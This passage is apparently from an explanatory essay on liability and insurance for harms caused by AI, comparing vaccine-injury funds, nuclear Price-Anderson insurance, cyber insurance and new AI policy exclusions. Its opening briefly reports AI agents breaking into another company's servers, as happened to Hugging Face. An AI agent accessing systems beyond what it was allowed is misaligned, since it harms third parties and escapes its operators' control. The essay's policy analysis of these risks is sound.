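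A company that connects an AI agent to its payment system is like a pilot. It can decide what the agent may do and how closely to watch it, and it might become careless if the developer had to pay for every loss. That is a good argument for making deployers pay part of the cost of their own accidents. It does not help a developer whose agents break into another company's servers, as happened to Hugging Face, which was less like the pilot than like someone whose house the plane hits.

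An 18-year limit on liability, or even an 18-month one, would also work differently for AI. Cessna could do little about a plane it had sold in 1965, but a developer that still runs an old model can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. The developer would have less reason to do so if it were exempt from liability.

### The fund for vaccine injuries

Between 1978 and 1981, families filed nine suits against American makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three makers withdrew, and the third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011). Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised against these diseases and polio by about a million.

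Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault scheme. A family applies to a special court, which consults a table that lists recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination each should appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the family does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it or that the maker did anything wrong. Compensation comes from a tax on each dose. Families must use the scheme before suing for more than $1,000. They can reject its decision and sue in an ordinary court, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that they can't do so over a vaccine's design.

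The scheme helped to keep vaccines available. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) compared four kinds of vaccine that the scheme covered with others that it did not, and found that production of the covered vaccines rose but development of new ones did not. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying for certain vaccines, production rose three to six times as much and companies invested more in development. The comparison rests on only a few vaccines, but it suggests that guaranteed customers encouraged companies more than protection from lawsuits did.

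A similar fund, which could be paid for by a small charge on each subscription, could help people hurt by chatbots. These people also have difficulty proving causation, but the vaccine table draws on medical evidence about which injuries follow which vaccine, and nobody has comparable evidence about chatbots.

The fund would also do little to encourage care, because a tax on each dose costs a careless maker as much as a careful one. Much of the pressure on vaccine makers to be careful comes instead from a regulator, which decides whether they may sell the product at all, but American AI developers don't need such permission.

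### What an insurer can do

Insurance has the same weakness as the vaccine tax if every company pays the same premium. Suppose an insurer charges the developer in the earlier example $2 million for full cover against the $100 million accident. If the premium is the same with or without the $1 million control, the developer has no reason to buy the control. But if the insurer inspects the system and charges $0.5 million when the control is working, the developer buys the control because it saves $1.5 million on the premium.

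An insurer can also make the developer pay the first part of any loss, refuse coverage until the developer fixes a fault, or refuse to pay a claim if the developer switched off a safeguard. Trout describes how some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

All this reduces accidents only if it outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, partly because people's judgement of such risks is especially biased.

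Insurance can help in particular when a developer is judgment-proof, like the one with $2 billion in assets that skipped a $100 million control against a $10 billion catastrophe. If the law required that developer to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $200 million without the control and $50 million with it. The control would then be worth buying, because it would save $150 million in premiums and cost $100 million. The law would have to compel the developer to buy the policy, because a company that can lose only $2 billion has no selfish reason to insure against a $10 billion loss. The developer would also have to find an insurer willing to sell it.

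### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, insurers would not cover American nuclear power companies for the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has amended several times, now divides the cost of an accident into layers.

1. The operator of each large nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of liability insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country contributes, up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. It pays in yearly instalments after the accident.
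3. Once these sources run out, at about $16 billion, the industry's liability ends. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

The insurance also covers suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, so victims don't have to work out whose mistake caused the accident. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up the defence that they were careful. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and no accident has been costly enough to require the shared fund.

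The case for copying the scheme is that it guarantees victims some money and gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. If OpenAI had to help pay for Anthropic's accidents, it would want to know how Anthropic runs its tests, and vice versa. Covering everyone in the supply chain would also spare victims the argument between developers, deployers and contractors over who was at fault.

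The nuclear figures would be hard to apply to AI, however, because more than 90 reactors share the cost and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Five developers paying $166 million each would raise only $830 million. To match the nuclear fund, they would each have to contribute about $3 billion, which the largest could afford but a start-up could not.

The cap is harder to defend. It limits what a company can lose, so it weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, and it may be far too low. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion. Supporters can answer that a developer with fewer assets than the cap couldn't pay more anyway, and that some companies might refuse to operate without a limit. The second argument is weaker for AI, since companies are already developing it without one.

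At a congressional panel in October 2026, experts discussed a version of the Act for AI. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that they doubted whether insurers could price such a fast-changing risk and worried that different companies' systems might share the same weaknesses. If one flaw caused accidents at several developers at once, the companies that were supposed to rescue one another would all need help at the same time. Nuclear plants also have a government regulator that licenses them and keeps inspectors on site, so their safety record is weak evidence of what insurance could achieve by itself.

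Trout would require the leading developers to insure only against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A single specialised insurer would not lose customers to a laxer competitor, and would have the resources to study the risk in depth. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear its own risk. One weakness of a mutual is that the companies under inspection would own the inspector. But each company would also be paying for the others' accidents, so they would have some reason to want strict inspections.

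### Why cyber insurance has helped only partly

Insurers have sold cover against hacking since the late 1990s, and had many of the same tools. For years, many set prices using questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. An insurer that asked harder questions risked losing the customer to one that didn't. Critics of regulation by insurance, whom Trout cites, say that competing insurers underprice risks in this way and encourage superficial compliance.

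Insurers also learned less from each attack than they might have. Companies often have a lawyer direct the investigation so that the findings stay confidential, and the lawyer may advise against a written report. This protects the company if its customers sue, but the insurer may not learn which precaution failed. The threat of liability thus makes it harder for insurers to get the information they need.

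When losses from ransomware rose sharply around 2020, insurers raised their prices, and many began to require customers to use a second login step. Insurers could therefore impose better security, but they mostly did so after losing money.

That sequence would be dangerous for AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers can't wait for enough claims to calculate a price, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. By the time an insurer had a good record of accidents involving one generation of agents, its customers would be using a newer one. They propose that insurers set prices based on how a system performs in tests, what safeguards it has and which industry it works in. A count like the AI Security Institute's 122 runs could then affect a company's premium, if the test resembled the way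 the company uses the system.

They also want insurers to share data on incidents. American anaesthetists did something similar by pooling records of malpractice claims, and Trout and colleagues credit the resulting advice with helping to bring about a sharp fall in deaths. Sharing is harder for an insurer that hopes to profit from knowing more than its rivals, but they expect that advantage to be short-lived anyway, because old data about AI goes out of date so quickly. (Like Trout, several of the co-authors work for insurance companies, and others work for AI developers, so many of them would benefit if this market grew.)

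### Exclusions and AI policies

Most insurers already cover some harm from AI without having decided to. Their older policies for professional mistakes, cyberattacks or general liability do not mention AI, so they may cover a claim involving it. The industry calls this "silent" cover. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, cites a report that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering an AI agent will not inspect the agent or charge less for a safer one.

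Silent cover can be expensive for both insurers and policyholders. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that did not clearly address such attacks. It spent years in court with its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage as well as for wrongs such as defamation. If a shop had this exclusion and its chatbot told a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products, the shop would have to pay for the customer's injuries itself.

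When an insurer excludes AI from a policy, a wealthy company has more reason to be careful, because it must again pay for its own losses. A small company may go bankrupt after the first claim and leave the victim with nothing, and no insurer will have inspected its system beforehand. Trout and colleagues think exclusions may be necessary but will leave businesses without help when they most need it.

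They still advise insurers to exclude some losses for now, including those from a failure at the company that supplies the underlying model. Three suppliers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The exclusion could leave a deployer with cover for its own mistakes but not for its supplier's, which are among the risks it can do least about.

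Insurers disagree about how far exclusions will spread. Anat Lior, a law professor who advises an insurer, told Douglas that ordinary policies might eventually cover AI, because it is becoming part of almost everything businesses do. She expects it will take a major accident for insurers to clarify whether policies that don't mention AI cover it.

Few policies explicitly cover AI so far, and those that do vary considerably. Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could cover a single company for billions of dollars by 2030, but only if they cooperate on data, standards and tests. For the largest catastrophes, the researchers suggest a mutual insurer for developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster happens, and government support. They also warn that insurers might suddenly withdraw after a disaster, as they did from terrorism cover after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The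 loss of that cover delayed construction and grounded aircraft.

Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy through Armilla, a Canadian company that tests a customer's model before insuring it. The policy can pay legal claims if the model later performs worse than it did in the test. For example, it might cover a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent over a year. It would not obviously cover a chatbot that had always given the wrong answer about bereavement fares, because its performance would not have fallen.
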